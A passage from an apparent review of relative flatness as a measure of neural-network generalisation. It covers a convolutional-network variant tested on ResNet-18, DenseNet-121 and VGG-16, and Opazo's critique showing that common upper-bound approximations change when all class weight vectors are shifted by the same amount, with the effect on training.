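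Petzka and colleagues report that relative flatness correlates more strongly with generalisation on CIFAR-10 than other flatness measures, and *FAM* (2023) uses it as a training penalty. Han and colleagues provide further support for the measure, but three of them also helped develop it. Harwani tested relative flatness independently and found transformers that were sharp by this measure but generalised perfectly on modular addition.

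### A version for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapt the measure to networks that average each output channel over the whole image before making a prediction. In these networks, the trace for the last layer has an exact formula,

‖φ̄‖² Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ),

where φ̄ is the average input to the layer and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. This avoids the random error of Hutchinson's method and takes much less time. To get their flatness score, they multiply each term of the sum by the squared length of the weights for that class.

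They fine-tuned 84 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the generalisation gap. (Spearman correlation, like Kendall's τ, compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) However, this may largely reflect the choice of optimiser, because the SGD networks had both lower scores and smaller gaps than the AdamW ones. The correlation was lower for two other architectures, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

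Data augmentation with random crops and flips raised test accuracy from 73.5 to 82.1 per cent and narrowed the generalisation gap, but the average score rose from 2.51 to 4.33 when it should have fallen. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, the correlation was still between 0.58 and 0.73. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found a similar pattern with adaptive sharpness.

Taleghani and colleagues also tried stopping training once the score settled, but it never settled enough to stop any of the 40 runs, which all continued to the 100-epoch limit. They report 81.6 per cent accuracy for these runs, compared with 79.7 per cent for stopping based on validation loss. The gain therefore came from training for longer rather than from using flatness to decide when to stop.

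### When the approximation changes the measure

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) criticises the way researchers compute relative flatness in practice. For one example, the exact last-layer measure is

κ = ‖φ‖² Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the class weight vectors wₖ, weighted by the predicted probabilities pₖ. Adding the same vector to every wₖ changes neither the predictions nor κ. But Han and colleagues use an upper bound that replaces the differences between the weight vectors with their total size:

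‖φ‖² (Σₖ‖wₖ‖²)(1 − Σₖpₖ²).

This bound does change. Taleghani and colleagues' score has the same problem because it also uses the size of each weight vector and leaves out the terms that pair different classes. The three classifiers in the table below have two classes and one feature, equal to 1, and make identical predictions.

| Weights for the two classes | Exact relative flatness | Upper bound | Convolutional score |
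|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 2, 0 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 101, 99 | 0.42 | 4,200 | 2,100 |

The second row sets the weights of one reference class to zero, a standard convention in statistics. Opazo proves that, on average, this doubles the upper bound compared with weights that sum to zero across the classes.

The effect is smaller in networks trained in the ordinary way. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the bound started 10 to 12 per cent above its value for centred weights, and weight decay then reduced the difference. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce errors as large as the one in the last row, but the bound can still be a bad training target. Training that rewards a high bound can raise it by adding the same vector to all the class weights, without increasing the exact sharpness.

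To test whether this affects training, Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting the weights of one network in each pair until its bound was 100 times larger. After one training step that included the bound, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In five pairs of full CIFAR-10 networks, the largest difference in predicted probability was at least 0.99. When Opazo subtracted the average class vector before computing the bound, the predictions within each pair stayed almost identical.

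Centring the weights fixes this problem but does not make the bound accurate. In transformers trained on modular addition, the centred bound was still 103 to 108 times the exact value.

The upper bound also fails as a guarantee for individual inputs, because the loss on a single example can have a nonzero slope even where the average slope is zero. Opazo constructs a minimum at which moving one input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise allowed by a published robustness guarantee based on the bound. This example does not contradict the theory of Petzka and colleagues, which concerns the average loss.

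Opazo also repeated the experiment in which Han and colleagues rewarded networks for being sharp. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 10.6 points below ordinary training on average. It then rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the reward and made the scheduled changes to the optimiser. This confirms that the intervention reduces accuracy and that the effect is reversible. But Han and colleagues claimed more specifically that the intervention delays generalisation until after the network has memorised its training data. None of Opazo's five runs clearly showed this delay. Three memorised the data but did not have a large enough gap in accuracy, and the other two had the gap but did not memorise the data. Runs with the centred bound and with the exact measure were also inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether networks need low relative flatness to generalise.
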